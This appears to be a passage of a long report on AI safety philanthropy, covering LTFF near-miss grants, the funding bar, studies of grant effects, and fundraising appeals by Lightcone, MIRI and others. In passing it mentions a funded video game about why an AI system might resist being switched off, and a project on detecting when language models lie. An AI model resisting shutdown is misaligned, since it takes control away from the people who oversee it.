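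A rejection for poor fit is weak evidence for or against a project, which may do better with a funder that has different interests. A rejection based on the applicant's record is evidence against the applicant but not the idea. If nobody else takes up the idea, the work remains undone, and a better applicant would help more than a bigger budget.

A rejection on the merits is evidence that a project isn't neglected, and much stronger evidence when several funders reached the same view independently. Funders make mistakes, so they will still reject some good projects. In the example, Alder rejects 72.5 projects, including 5 of the 25 good ones, and finding and funding those 5 takes another careful reader as well as more money. Studies of what rejected applicants went on to do can help show how often funders reject good projects.

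A rejection by SFF in 2021 was probably stronger evidence against a project than one in 2025. Mowshowitz struggled to find worthy applications as an SFF evaluator in 2021, but found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025, when many of the organisations were growing beyond what SFF could support.

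## Projects that narrowly missed the bar

The applications a funder comes closest to funding, but can't for lack of money, are the best guide to what more money would buy. The LTFF published ten such near misses in November 2023. Its August examples had covered a very wide range of possible budgets, because nobody knew how much donors would give. By November Parikh and Zhang had a better idea of what the fund could spend each month, so they could describe the applications closest to the bar.

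The ten projects are fictional. Parikh and Zhang based each on one to three real applications from the previous three months and changed the details so that nobody could recognise the applicants. They chose some of the most promising projects the fund had recently turned down, so the average rejected application was worse. Five of the ten were:

- nine months of research on what language models know and how to detect when they lie, by someone who had two workshop papers and had done fairly well with a smaller LTFF grant ($50,000)
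- six months for a software engineer with seven years at well-known technology companies to move into AI safety ($50,000)
- a year of independent alignment research by someone with several well-received posts ($130,000)
- a report to persuade investors to press AI companies and chipmakers for safer practices ($30,000)
- a lawyer's fees, so that a British researcher at a Washington think tank could get the green card that most national security jobs in the US government require ($10,000)

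Together, the ten projects would have cost $467,000. Nine concerned AI, and the other was a study of how Australia would cope with a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. Parikh and Zhang did not publish how many similar applications the fund had rejected or what those would have cost, so nobody can work out the funding gap from the list.

A reader asked whether applicants would do the same work for 80% of what they had requested. The fund replied that it already made such offers fairly often, but many applicants had other options and found a 20% cut unattractive. It added that grants just above the bar looked much like the ones it had rejected.

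In November 2024 the fund published nine more fictional cases, drawn from the previous six months. They included $25,000 to finish a book on AI and international law, $50,000 for a year of AI safety events and training in Southeast Asia, and $175,000 for three years of a doctorate on predicting how AI systems behave. The smallest was $6,000 for someone with a full-time job to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs. This list is harder to use as evidence of unmet need, because it mixes projects the fund narrowly accepted with ones it narrowly rejected, and the fund did not say which were which.

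The applicants near the bar look stronger in the second list. Six of the nine had published papers, compared with two of the ten a year earlier, even though the bar had probably fallen since then. Either the pool had improved or the managers were writing more flattering profiles.

### How the bar came down

*May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) traces the bar over those eleven months. After the increase at the end of 2022, the fund raised the bar several more times as its own reserves ran low, and the bar peaked in about September 2023. The managers gave no score for the peak, but the threshold had been 2.9 in August and may have gone higher. Donations then used up all of Open Philanthropy's match, and by the time the report came out in June 2024 the bar was back at about its early-2023 level of 2.5.

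Zhang told donors that the fund would now narrowly accept projects like the ten on the 2023 list, which it had narrowly rejected in November. The quality of the ideas had not changed in seven months, so this is good evidence that a lack of money had kept them out. The rejected applicants did not necessarily get funded, since some might have taken other jobs by the spring.

The fund's public grants follow a similar course. These are totals of the grants that Zhang listed, by award date:

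| Month | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 9 | $390,000 |
| August | 8 | $400,000 |
| September | 8 | $165,000 |
| October | 19 | $514,000 |
| November | 7 | $208,000 |
| December | 7 | $268,000 |
| January 2024 | 7 | $421,000 |
| February | 7 | $184,000 |
| March | 16 | $1,119,000 |

The list leaves out 13 grants that the recipients wanted to keep private and a few that the managers described separately, so the true totals are somewhat higher. The number of grants was lowest in September and more than doubled in October, after the fundraising appeal had succeeded. At least two of the October grants paid graduates of SERI MATS to continue their research, the kind of application Habryka had said was waiting for money.

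From November to February, the grants on the list totaled an average of $270,000 a month, about half of what the fund said in September it could afford. Award dates may lag behind decisions, and the managers may have been saving some of the money. But the fund was also short of people to read applications, and judging from the winter totals, money seems to have stopped being its only limit.

Over the eleven months, the managers recommended $6.29 million in grants and paid out $5.36 million, to 141 recipients. They accepted 159 of 825 applications, or 19.3%. Excluding applications rejected without a full evaluation, the rate was 23.7%. Both rates were about half those from January 2022 to April 2023.

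Those rates allow a rough estimate of how much the higher bar excluded. If the fund had kept accepting 37.4% of all applications, it would have made about 309 grants, 150 more than it did. At the period's average of about $39,600, the extra grants would have cost $5.9 million. The fund's target of $1 million a month gives a similar estimate, since $11 million over eleven months is $4.7 million more than it recommended. Neither estimate is very solid, because the first assumes that the two periods' applications were equally good, and the second depends on a target whose calculation the fund never published. Both cover the whole period, so they don't show that the shortage was much worse in September than in March.

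The payout report also shows that whether a project near the bar got funded could depend on which manager handled the application. The LTFF gave $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that runs about 15 websites and other projects for people in AI safety. The manager in charge of the application strongly supported it. Two others looked at it in detail and were not convinced that it met the bar, partly because they thought the group was taking on too much and that newcomers might find its work unimpressive. The managers voted to approve the grant. Zhang explained that the fund generally leans towards a grant when one manager is very excited and the others are neutral, because this is more likely to find the rare project that does a great deal of good.

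### A higher bar for interpretability

In the same period the LTFF became stricter about funding mechanistic interpretability, for a reason that had little to do with its own finances. This research tries to work out, part by part, how a neural network produces its answers, and the fund had paid for a lot of it. Logan Smith received $40,000 every six months for two years, and his team used a technique called a sparse autoencoder to find easily interpretable directions inside language models. Anthropic published similar work at around the same time, and Zhang believed that it later hired some of the independent researchers the LTFF had supported.

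People disagree about how much the independent work contributed. A senior figure in technical AI safety who did not work at Anthropic read a draft of Zhang's account and objected strongly that only Anthropic's version gave enough evidence for other researchers to build on. Zhang found this plausible but wasn't convinced.

Because companies and other funders now wanted to pay for interpretability, the LTFF raised its bar for interpretability applications, in part to encourage people to work on other problems. It called the change mild to moderate, and the largest grant on its public list was still $275,000 for an interpretability research platform.

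An interpretability application that missed the bar in 2024 may therefore have been better than an application in another area that cleared it. If the applicant could get a job at Anthropic or a grant from another funder, as the LTFF expected, it would be a mistake to count the rejected application as good work that lacked money. A funder that considers what others will fund can be expected to have near misses like this even when it has plenty of money.

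### Would they have succeeded?

Showing that a project was rejected for lack of money is easier than showing that it would have achieved anything. Some grants made when the bar was low look poor in hindsight. In July 2022 the LTFF approved $100,000 for a company to make a video game about why an AI system might resist being switched off. Almost two years later, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum could find no trace of it. Habryka, who had evaluated the application, said he probably wouldn't make the grant again, because of the missing results and because money was scarcer. He added that most early-stage projects produce nothing. The critic had picked this grant from the database as an example, so it doesn't show how often such grants fail.

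Comparing everyone a fund accepted with everyone it rejected would not settle the matter either, because the accepted applicants were better to begin with. Economists handle this with regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above the bar with those just below it. If the bar is 2.5, applicants who scored 2.4 and 2.6 are nearly the same, and which side they landed on may have depended on one reader's mood. If those just above the bar do much better over the next few years, the money is the likely reason.

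In practice the researcher uses a wider range of scores and fits a line on each side of the bar:

outcome = *a* + *b* × (score − bar) + *c* × funded × (score − bar) + *τ* × funded

Here "funded" is 1 for applicants above the bar and 0 for those below. The terms with *b* and *c* capture the tendency of better-rated applicants to do better. The remaining jump at the bar, *τ*, is the effect of the grant. Donors want to know this effect because a little more money would go to the people just below the bar.

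Funders sometimes reject applicants above the bar and fund applicants below it. If 80% of applicants just above the bar and 10% of those just below get grants, crossing the bar raises the chance of a grant by only 70 percentage points. If applicants just above the bar publish 0.7 more papers on average than those just below, the effect of a grant is 0.7 papers divided by the 0.7 increase in the chance of a grant, or one paper.

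Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used this approach in a 2011 study, *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, which covered all applications from 1980 to 2000 for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They needed the correction just described because the NIH mostly funds applications in order of their review scores but makes exceptions. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They attributed this small effect to rejected applicants finding money elsewhere. In a companion study of NIH fellowships for researchers who had just finished their doctorates, the effect was again about one paper, but that was an increase of 20%.

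*The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, uses every review score and decision for recent PhDs who applied to a €2 billion Dutch grant programme. Applicants just above the funding line received more than twice as much research money over the following eight years as those just below it, a difference of about €180,000. The researchers found no sign that achievements made possible by the first grant explained the gap. Winning a grant seems to have been an advantage in itself, and some of the gap arose because unsuccessful applicants applied less often afterwards.

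*Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019), by Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang, compared 623 junior scientists who had narrowly missed an NIH grant with 561 who had narrowly won one. Missing out raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by more than 10 percentage points. Yet about 16% of the papers by near-miss scientists who stayed were among the most cited 5% in their field, against 13% for the winners. The near misses still came out ahead when the researchers removed a matching share of the weakest winners, to test whether the gap arose only because the weakest near misses had quit.

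### What carries over to small AI safety grants

If Jacob and Lefgren's main result held for the LTFF, most applicants it narrowly rejected would have found other money and done the same work, and the funding gap would matter little. Applicants did sometimes find other money. While the LTFF was considering a year's stipend for a biosecurity researcher, the researcher secured most of the money elsewhere, and the fund paid only the remaining $17,000.

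But NIH applicants are mostly established scientists with laboratories and several places to apply. An LTFF grant was often the applicant's whole income, and in 2023 few of the fund's better applicants had also approached Open Philanthropy. These applicants resemble the new PhDs in the companion study more than the laboratory heads, so a grant probably made more difference to them. The effect probably shrank as other funders began making small grants in 2025 and 2026.

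The Dutch result probably carries over best, because it concerns people at the start of their careers. In its 2023 appeal, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) wrote that early grants let people test whether they suit the work and prepare to approach larger funders. But if a first grant mainly helps someone win the next one, some of its apparent benefit comes at the expense of other applicants. If two researchers are equally good and the one with an earlier LTFF grant gets a larger grant from another funder, the LTFF's money has changed which of them works in the field without increasing the number who do. This matters less when funders are looking for more people to support, because both can get money.

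The third study does not show that rejection benefits AI safety researchers. The NIH lost more than a tenth of the applicants it narrowly rejected, even though years of training tied them to medical research. The loss is probably greater in AI safety, because a software engineer who misses a grant to enter the field can quickly return to a technology company, but nobody has measured it.

Papers and citations are also a poor measure of what small AI safety grants are meant to achieve. Some pay for moving house or a conference visit, and others for research that recipients publish on a blog. Much of the benefit may also come from a few exceptional grants, which a comparison of averages near the bar could easily miss.

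### How the LTFF's scores could answer the question

The LTFF's average scores and known thresholds are most of the data such a study needs. Zhang and Parikh (2023) explained in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* that the scores are most precise near the threshold, which is the part of the scale a regression discontinuity relies on. The method also requires quality to change smoothly there, and the fund's remark that grants on either side of the bar looked alike is some evidence that it does.

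The change in the funding bar allows another comparison. Applications with an average rating of 2.3 were funded in spring 2022 but rejected in spring 2023. The researcher could compare how the two groups had fared two years after applying. The managers estimated that 28% of the grants from earlier in 2022 fell between the old and new bars, probably several dozen in all. Differences between the two years would make the result harder to interpret, since the collapse of FTX and the rapid growth of the field affected everyone's prospects.

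The biggest problem is that the managers knew the bar and could adjust their scores to it, so the projects just above it may be the ones with a determined supporter. The vote on Alignment Ecosystem Development is an example. A researcher could check for this by counting applications in narrow bands of scores. If there were 20 between 2.4 and 2.5 and 60 between 2.5 and 2.6, the managers had probably been raising their favourites' scores to clear the bar. The first manager's score, given before the others joined in, might be a better basis for the comparison, although that manager also knew the bar.

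The number of applications limits what the fund could learn. If 40% of applicants just below the bar and 60% of those just above it were working in AI safety two years later, a simple comparison would need about 95 people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and fitting the lines would take more. The fund evaluated 672 applications in the eleven months to March 2024, most of them not close to the bar, so the study would probably need at least two years of applications. If the true rates were 50% and 60%, it would need about 385 people on each side, which may be more applicants near the bar than the fund has ever had. And if one grant in 50 is exceptional, a group of 95 would contain about two, far too few to show whether funding produces more of them.

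Even a study that could detect only a large effect would be useful, because much of the case for urgent donations in 2023 depended on the effect being large and on a few months without money driving promising people out of the field.

### The evaluations the fund promised

In August 2023 the LTFF said it was working with outside investigators to evaluate its past grants. It hoped to learn how they compared with Open Philanthropy's grants and which kinds had achieved the most. The evaluation's depth would depend partly on how much money EA Funds had for its own running costs.

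The researcher Nuño Sempere made an earlier attempt, working mostly alone from public information. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) rated the outcomes of 23 of the fund's first small grants. Six had done better than expected, five had done about as well as expected, and six had disappointed or failed. There was too little information to judge the other six. The review covered only grants the fund had made, so it could not show what rejected applicants had done without a grant from it.

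The evaluations promised in 2023 seem never to have been published. In June 2024, during the argument over the video game, Parikh said that the fund had commissioned some work but was unhappy with the results. He was looking for a better approach and thought it should be a priority for the second half of the year. Recipients already sent progress reports every six months, so the fund had some information on outcomes, but it did not compile that into a public assessment.

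A commenter in the same discussion suggested spending about 2% of grant money on outside evaluation. For the eleven months to March 2024, that would have been about $107,000, or $760 for each grant paid. At $100 an hour, the most EA Funds paid its contractors, this would have covered seven or eight hours per grant, enough to read a final report, talk to the recipient and ask one expert. Following up with rejected applicants would have cost extra.

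The fund closed in August 2026, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. EA Funds called it highly impactful but gave no figures for what the grants had achieved. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* does not mention the evaluations. It says the managers chose not to pass on the fund's name because its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people.

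Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has made firmer commitments. It plans quarterly reports with some assessment of impact, the first due before the end of 2026. It has also agreed to an outside evaluation in early 2027, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, had evaluated the LTFF before and found it difficult, partly because the LTFF was not set up to be evaluated. The new fund could avoid that problem by recording each manager's first score and asking applicants, when they apply, for permission to contact them two years later, whether or not they get a grant.

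## 2024 and 2025: what organisations' fundraising appeals show

In June 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, narrowed what it would fund. Several AI safety organisations that had lost a funder then appealed to the public for money. Anyone can see how much they asked for, how much they raised and whether they survived, whereas individuals who fail to get a grant usually leave no such public record.

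### What Good Ventures stopped funding

Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", which it did not name, and by default take up no new causes in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area, and it was not closing any whole programme. It said that rapid expansion had stretched its leaders too thin, and that they wanted to pursue fewer strategies and feel more committed to them. It expected to miss significant opportunities as a result and hoped other donors would take on some of them.

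For example, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Berger (2024), in *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, wrote that Good Ventures would not fund research on whether digital minds could matter morally, which his staff had wanted to explore. He added that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention. The higher bar could affect many more projects than the 5% figure suggests, because it also applied to areas that Good Ventures was keeping.

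Some readers of Berger's post thought Moskovitz was mainly worried about his reputation. He replied in the comments that energy, stress and political influence also limited him more than money did, and that he had cut the areas where he had little conviction and expected the most trouble. Habryka objected that this was a blacklist of methods and associations, since Lightcone could get nothing even though it worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still wanted to fund. Moskovitz answered that he had to cut broadly because "I can't know all our grantees". He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, the people around LessWrong who try to improve human reasoning and who were among the first to worry about AI.

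This differs from the LTFF's shortage in 2023 because the money existed. Open Philanthropy's staff may well have liked the work, but the donor did not want to fund it.

Readers also argued about whether the foundation would support conservative groups. After the US election that November, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, confirmed in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. But he thought this should hardly affect anyone's plans, because Open Philanthropy recommended such work to other donors. He said millions of dollars were available, perhaps tens of millions, but years of searching had turned up only a few projects good enough to fund.

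Habryka replied that Muehlhauser didn't meet most of the people who could do this work, partly because of choices Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had made. If he was right, the search would have found too few capable people even if enough existed. Habryka also estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation and supplied about 95% of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser disputed the 95%, especially for his own team. If the $600 million is right, the withdrawal involved at most $30 million a year, spread over global health and animal welfare as well as AI.

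Even a small cut by such a large donor can remove most of one organisation's income. In the discussion thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, someone from the research group Rethink Priorities wrote that the exits had hit its work on invertebrates and wild animals, and probably its work on digital minds. Another donor had promised to keep its insect research going through 2026. But someone also replied on behalf of Manifund and two related projects, which had never received money from Open Philanthropy.

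In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed course, according to an update under Berger's post. It was again open to funding work on digital minds, and would consider more right-of-centre AI policy work case by case.

### Lightcone's two appeals

Lightcone had begun losing Open Philanthropy's support before the announcement. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure — General Support (2023)* records $2.96 million over two years, of which $370,000 was an "exit grant" for work unrelated to LessWrong. After the announcement, its remaining support was due to end too.

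On 30 November 2024, Habryka, in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, asked the public for $3 million to cover the next twelve months. Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank. It had once depended on three large funders. The FTX Future Fund was gone, and Lightcone had returned about half of that fund's money and spent another 15% on lawyers. Good Ventures would accept no more recommendations to fund Lightcone. The third funder, SFF, remained, but Tallinn had advanced Lightcone $1.7 million to settle with FTX's creditors and would pay only half of SFF's future recommendations until he had recovered $1.29 million. If the three funders had been about equal, Lightcone could expect roughly a sixth of its old income. It had already shrunk from about $8 million a year to $3 million.

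Habryka closed Lightcone's appeal in January 2025 with just over $2.1 million, and expected another $100,000 to $200,000. He had feared that raising less than $2 million would mean shutting down or making very deep cuts. Lightcone narrowly avoided both, and further donations over the year brought its income to roughly what it spent, $3.1 million.

About a third of the original request was not for new work. Lightcone owed $1 million a year in interest on Lighthaven, its conference campus in Berkeley, and had put off one year's payment because of the FTX collapse. The $3 million would have covered two payments at once.

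One reader of this first appeal asked why the six staff, who together cost about $1.4 million a year, didn't halve their pay. Lightcone's policy was to pay staff about 70% of what they could earn in industry. Halving salaries would have saved about $700,000, roughly a third of the $2 million Lightcone needed to avoid closing or making very deep cuts, but some staff might have left.

A year later, Lightcone appealed for donations again, with less than a month's money in the bank. It needed $2 million to continue as before, and if it raised less than $1.4 million, Habryka expected to shut it down and sell the campus. Lightcone survived, and in 2026 it opened Lightcone Commons.

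The appeals also tried to show that Lightcone deserved the money. They cited a 2020 survey in which Open Philanthropy asked people it thought were doing valuable work what had helped them. In that survey, LessWrong cost $46 per weighted point of impact, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum. These figures are useful because Open Philanthropy, not Lightcone, chose the people and the weights.

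For the 2023 survey, Habryka divided the number of times people mentioned each organisation by its spending. Lightcone ranked first with 6.8 mentions per $1 million, ahead of 80,000 Hours with 6.4. Open Philanthropy had rounded the counts to the nearest five, which alone could have reversed the order. Habryka called the calculation an abuse of numbers and took it to show only that Lightcone was competitive. Still, it is fair evidence that one of the field's best-regarded organisations nearly closed because of who its donors were.

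### AI Safety Camp, Apart Research and the Center for AI Policy

Not every warning of closure came true. In January 2024, the organisers of AI Safety Camp, an online programme where newcomers do research in teams, published an appeal titled *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. They had run the current edition without funding and said they wouldn't run another that way. The camp continued. SFF recommended $200,000 for it in 2025, and by July 2026 the camp was trying to raise $50,000 for its twelfth edition.

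Apart Research runs short research competitions and helps participants turn the results into papers. In mid-2025 it warned that its funding was about to run out and tried to raise a year's budget on Manifund. The campaign had raised $619,921 of its $954,800 goal when it closed in July, according to *Apart Research — Total Funding Raised* on Longterm Wiki, an automated reference site that took its figures from the Manifund page. A year later Apart had about four full-time staff and was still running competitions, partly on grants restricted to particular projects. The appeal had therefore kept it going, but it was raising money again, this time up to $820,000.

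The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, ran out of money and shut down in 2025, after its director, Jason Green-Lowe, had asked for donations that spring. He complained that he had never known what Open Philanthropy expected for $2 million, such as how many bills his staff should have helped to edit or how many meetings with officials they should have held.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the centre's closure was a loss. Informed funders may have read its record and decided that the money would do more good elsewhere, which is an example of the adverse selection problem. They may also have misjudged it, and without stated criteria neither Green-Lowe nor a possible donor could check. The closure shows that even an organisation with a staff and a public record could fail to find a replacement funder. It is not good evidence that the whole field was short of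 money, because other AI safety organisations were finding funding that year.

### MIRI's shortfall and what came after it

MIRI set the highest goal of the group, asking for $6 million in December 2025 in its first fundraiser since 2019. By then its researchers had become much more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time, and MIRI was concentrating on warning the public and governments. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) gives unusually complete figures. About 350 people gave $1.8 million, and SFF added $1.6 million in matching funds. More than half of the donors were new, though the 155 returning donors gave 62% of the money.

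MIRI received about $515,000 before 25 December and nearly $1.3 million from then on, including $582,000 on New Year's Eve. On 24 December, the appeal would have seemed to be failing badly.

MIRI ended its fundraiser $2.6 million short of its goal and expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. In January, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the goal, and shortly afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million. The two gifts totalled almost five times the shortfall and, together with the fundraiser, roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

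The $10 million came from the donor who had told Habryka in 2024 that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, in which MIRI had been a central organisation. An estimate of what MIRI could raise would have been far too low if it had treated the 2024 exits as permanent.

| Appeal | Goal | Raised when it closed | Share of goal | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, November 2024 | $3 million | just over $2.1 million | 70% | Survived, appealed again a year later |
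| Apart Research, mid-2025 | $954,800 | $619,921 | 65% | About four full-time staff in July 2026 |
| MIRI, December 2025 | $6 million | $3.4 million | 57% | Two donors added $12.9 million |

All three organisations missed their goals by at least 30%, and all three carried on. The shortfalls in the table total $3.8 million, but this is a poor estimate of how much good work went unfunded. Most of it comes from MIRI, which soon had much more than it had asked for. A fundraising goal combines what an organisation needs to survive with what it would like for growth and reserves. The amount below which it would close is a much better measure of need, if readers believe it.

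Fundraising appeals may overstate need, because an organisation that says it can manage without donations will receive fewer. Published outcomes are also an unrepresentative sample. MIRI wrote a detailed retrospective after its most successful fundraiser ever, but staff who lose their jobs when a fundraiser fails have little reason to write one. Early totals can also be too low. MIRI's January count of direct donations rose from just over $1.6 million to $1.8 million once cheques and employers' matching gifts had come in.

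### The donor guides

Most small donors can't compare dozens of appeals, so two people who had evaluated applications for SFF's 2024 round published guides to help them. Mowshowitz posted a long list of organisations in November 2024 and another a year later. He roughly rated how much more money each organisation could use and, separately, how confident he was that it was worth supporting. Both ratings are needed because a weak organisation can badly need money and an excellent one may already have enough. His ratings depend heavily on his own views and on short reviews of applications.

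Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, tried to identify the kinds of work Good Ventures had stopped funding in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (December 2024). His categories included many Republican-leaning think tanks, the rationality community, outreach to high-school students, and questions that would remain even if AI did what people intended, such as digital sentience. He guessed that organisations in these categories had access to only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money, and that they had faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others in SFF's round.

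If the bar was twice as high, a dollar given to the best of these projects that missed out would have done about twice as much good as a dollar at the usual bar. Todd's range is therefore one of the few numerical estimates of the good lost through the withdrawal, though it is one evaluator's impression from one round. It also conflicts with Muehlhauser's statement that conservative policy work had more money than good projects. Todd and Muehlhauser could both be right about different organisations. In 2025, SFF recommended $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, one of Todd's examples of a think tank that Good Ventures would not fund.

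Todd's list of possibilities included Lightcone. He thought LessWrong had been cost-effective at attracting people to the field, but that the value of the conference campus depended on what a donor thought of the rationality community in the San Francisco Bay Area. He offered the list as a rough lower bound on what another $10 million could do, not as a blanket recommendation, and thought a donor could probably beat it with some work.

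The two guides were not independent opinions on the organisations they both listed, because Mowshowitz and Todd had read applications in the same round and discussed them with the same evaluators. SFF had also already used Mowshowitz and Todd's judgement to distribute Tallinn's money.

### What a matching pledge changes

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began giving some of its money as matching pledges. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* defines these as commitments to match outside donations at a set rate, such as 0.5, 1 or 3 dollars for each dollar, up to a limit. SFF wanted organisations to find more donors and depend less on its rounds. Its software rated applicants higher if they agreed to take some or all of their money this way, because it counted the good that the outside donations would do.

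About $9.7 million of the $34.3 million that SFF recommended was conditional on matching. It listed matching pledges for 29 projects, and some received almost nothing else. Only $200,000 of FAR AI's $919,000 was unconditional, and only $20,000 of the $1,014,000 for the research programme PIBBSS. To collect the rest, they had to raise money from other donors. Because SFF had given organisations this reason to run appeals, the number of appeals in late 2025 is a poor guide to how short of money the field was.

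Matching also makes the totals harder to interpret. MIRI's $3.4 million includes the $1.6 million match, so the public gave $1.8 million, or 30% of the $6 million goal.

A gift brings in extra matching money only if the organisation would not have collected the whole match without it. MIRI's donors gave about $195,000 more than they needed to claim the full match from SFF. If SFF matched donations one for one, a $10,000 gift added only $10,000, because MIRI would have received the whole match anyway. The same gift would have added $20,000 if the campaign had fallen short. On 24 December, MIRI had raised less than a third of the required sum, so donors could not be sure that it would reach the full match.

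Tallinn can also give any unclaimed match to other projects later, so much of the matching money may not be new to the field, as with Open Philanthropy's match for the LTFF in 2023.

Match rates also vary widely. SFF's match for Lightcone's second appeal was 12.5%, up to $325,000, so a $1,000 donation could bring in at most another $125.

### Forecasting what a gift would add

In 2026 FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research and forecasting tools, tried to estimate what donations would change. It took 18 AI safety proposals that were open on 31 July, from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and elsewhere, with requests totalling $15.8 million. For each one, its AI forecaster estimated the chance of an outcome by the end of 2028 if a donor gave nothing, part of the request or all of it. Each outcome was a public act that required commitment from an outsider and relied on the project's new work,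 such as a government citing it or a leading AI company using its tools in an official evaluation.

In the zero case, the donor gives nothing, but others still might. The difference between the forecasts is therefore an estimate of the gift's counterfactual effect, which appeals rarely include.

| Project | Full request | Chance with no gift | Chance with full gift | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
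| ControlAI | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 |
| Apart Research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% | 22 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $400,000 | 38% | 55% | 17 |
| Abram Demski's research | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 11 |
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 |
| Forethought | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | 9 |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 3 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 |

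Across all 18 projects, the average chance of success was 33% without the donor's gift and 47% with the full amount. By that estimate, about 70% of a fully funded project's expected results would have happened anyway.

The partial amounts add up to $3.3 million, a fifth of the total requested, but they produced 45% of the total gain. ControlAI, which persuades politicians to sign statements about AI risk, gained 15 points from its first $250,000 and 16 from the next $750,000. Adding points across such different outcomes is crude, but it suggests that the full requests overstate the urgent need, as does the gap between Lightcone's survival figure and its goal.

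FutureSearch explained each forecast, and the explanations may be more useful than the percentages. Several of the "open" proposals were out of date. Timaeus was still listed with a request from mid-2024 but had since merged into the much larger Resolution. Apart's warning about expiring funds was a year old. Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher, had received nothing through grantmaking.ai but had raised roughly $52,000 on Manifund. Demski, who studies how AI systems could come to trust their successors, already had money through 2026 and another $100,000 arranged. A total of open requests would have included all of these in full.

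The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent AI systems from causing suffering on a vast scale, was a better example of unmet need. Its $400,000 appeal, which would have helped it hire one to three empirical researchers, was still largely unfilled, though it had enough money from SFF and other institutions to stay open.

Each forecast measures only one thing that a project might achieve, and the targets differed. ControlAI's was signatures from 250 parliamentarians in rich countries outside the United States, while Forethought's was two official documents that used its new research as a basis for action. Forethought's 9-point gain may mean only that officials and AI companies seldom credit think tanks in writing, even when they have taken their advice. The ranking is therefore not a reliable guide to which project deserves money, and FutureSearch warned against using it as one.

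FutureSearch's forecaster did not contact applicants. It also spent little effort on warning signs that would barely affect the chance of a citation, including ones that might decide whether a careful donor gave. FutureSearch left out projects that the method did not suit, such as community spaces. Nobody will know until the end of 2028 how many of the 18 outcomes happened. Even then, each project will have received only one level of funding, so the comparison that matters most to donors, between giving and not giving, will still depend on the forecaster's judgement.

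## Surveys and landscape reports that estimate the gap

Fundraising appeals show what particular organisations lacked. To estimate the gap across the whole field, people have added up what funders spend, asked organisations and researchers what they are short of, or relied on the largest funder's opinion of what it leaves unfunded. None of these methods has produced a dollar figure for good work that lacked money, and even the spending totals are much less certain than they look.

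### Adding up what funders spent

Stephen McAleese published *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* in 2023 and updated it in January 2025. McAleese used the grant databases of Open Philanthropy, SFF, the LTFF and a few other funders to add up each year's grants for work on risks from advanced AI, excluding grants on fairness, privacy or jobs. For 2024, McAleese found $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, $13.2 million from SFF and $4 million from the LTFF, about $81 million in all.

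McAleese subtracted Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF ($3.1 million in 2023) from Open Philanthropy's total to avoid counting them twice. Government funding can overlap with philanthropic funding too. Of the $20 million the US National Science Foundation planned to spend on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, $5 million came from Open Philanthropy.

McAleese's main total leaves out companies and universities, which are harder to estimate. For companies, McAleese guessed the size of the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture, multiplied by a typical salary, and roughly doubled the result to cover offices, computing and other costs. The result was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. For universities, estimates ranged from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending on whose research counted as AI safety. McAleese chose $1 million,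 plus the National Science Foundation's programme.

The largest error in McAleese's estimate may be the figure for Open Philanthropy, which looked the most solid. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's own 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million, 2.6 times McAleese's figure. The $104 million difference is six times what McAleese counted for SFF and the LTFF together. Some of it probably comes from differing definitions, and some from grants that Open Philanthropy published late or not at all.

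Estimates can also be too high when they count a donor's wealth as spending. A reader of McAleese's post compiled a table that totaled $189 million a year. It included $30 million for the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, because the reader assumed that the institute could sell a huge cryptocurrency gift it had received for $300 million and would spend the money over ten years. According to Manifund, the institute's grants for 2025 came to $7.08 million.

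### How the Funder Bulletin fills the holes

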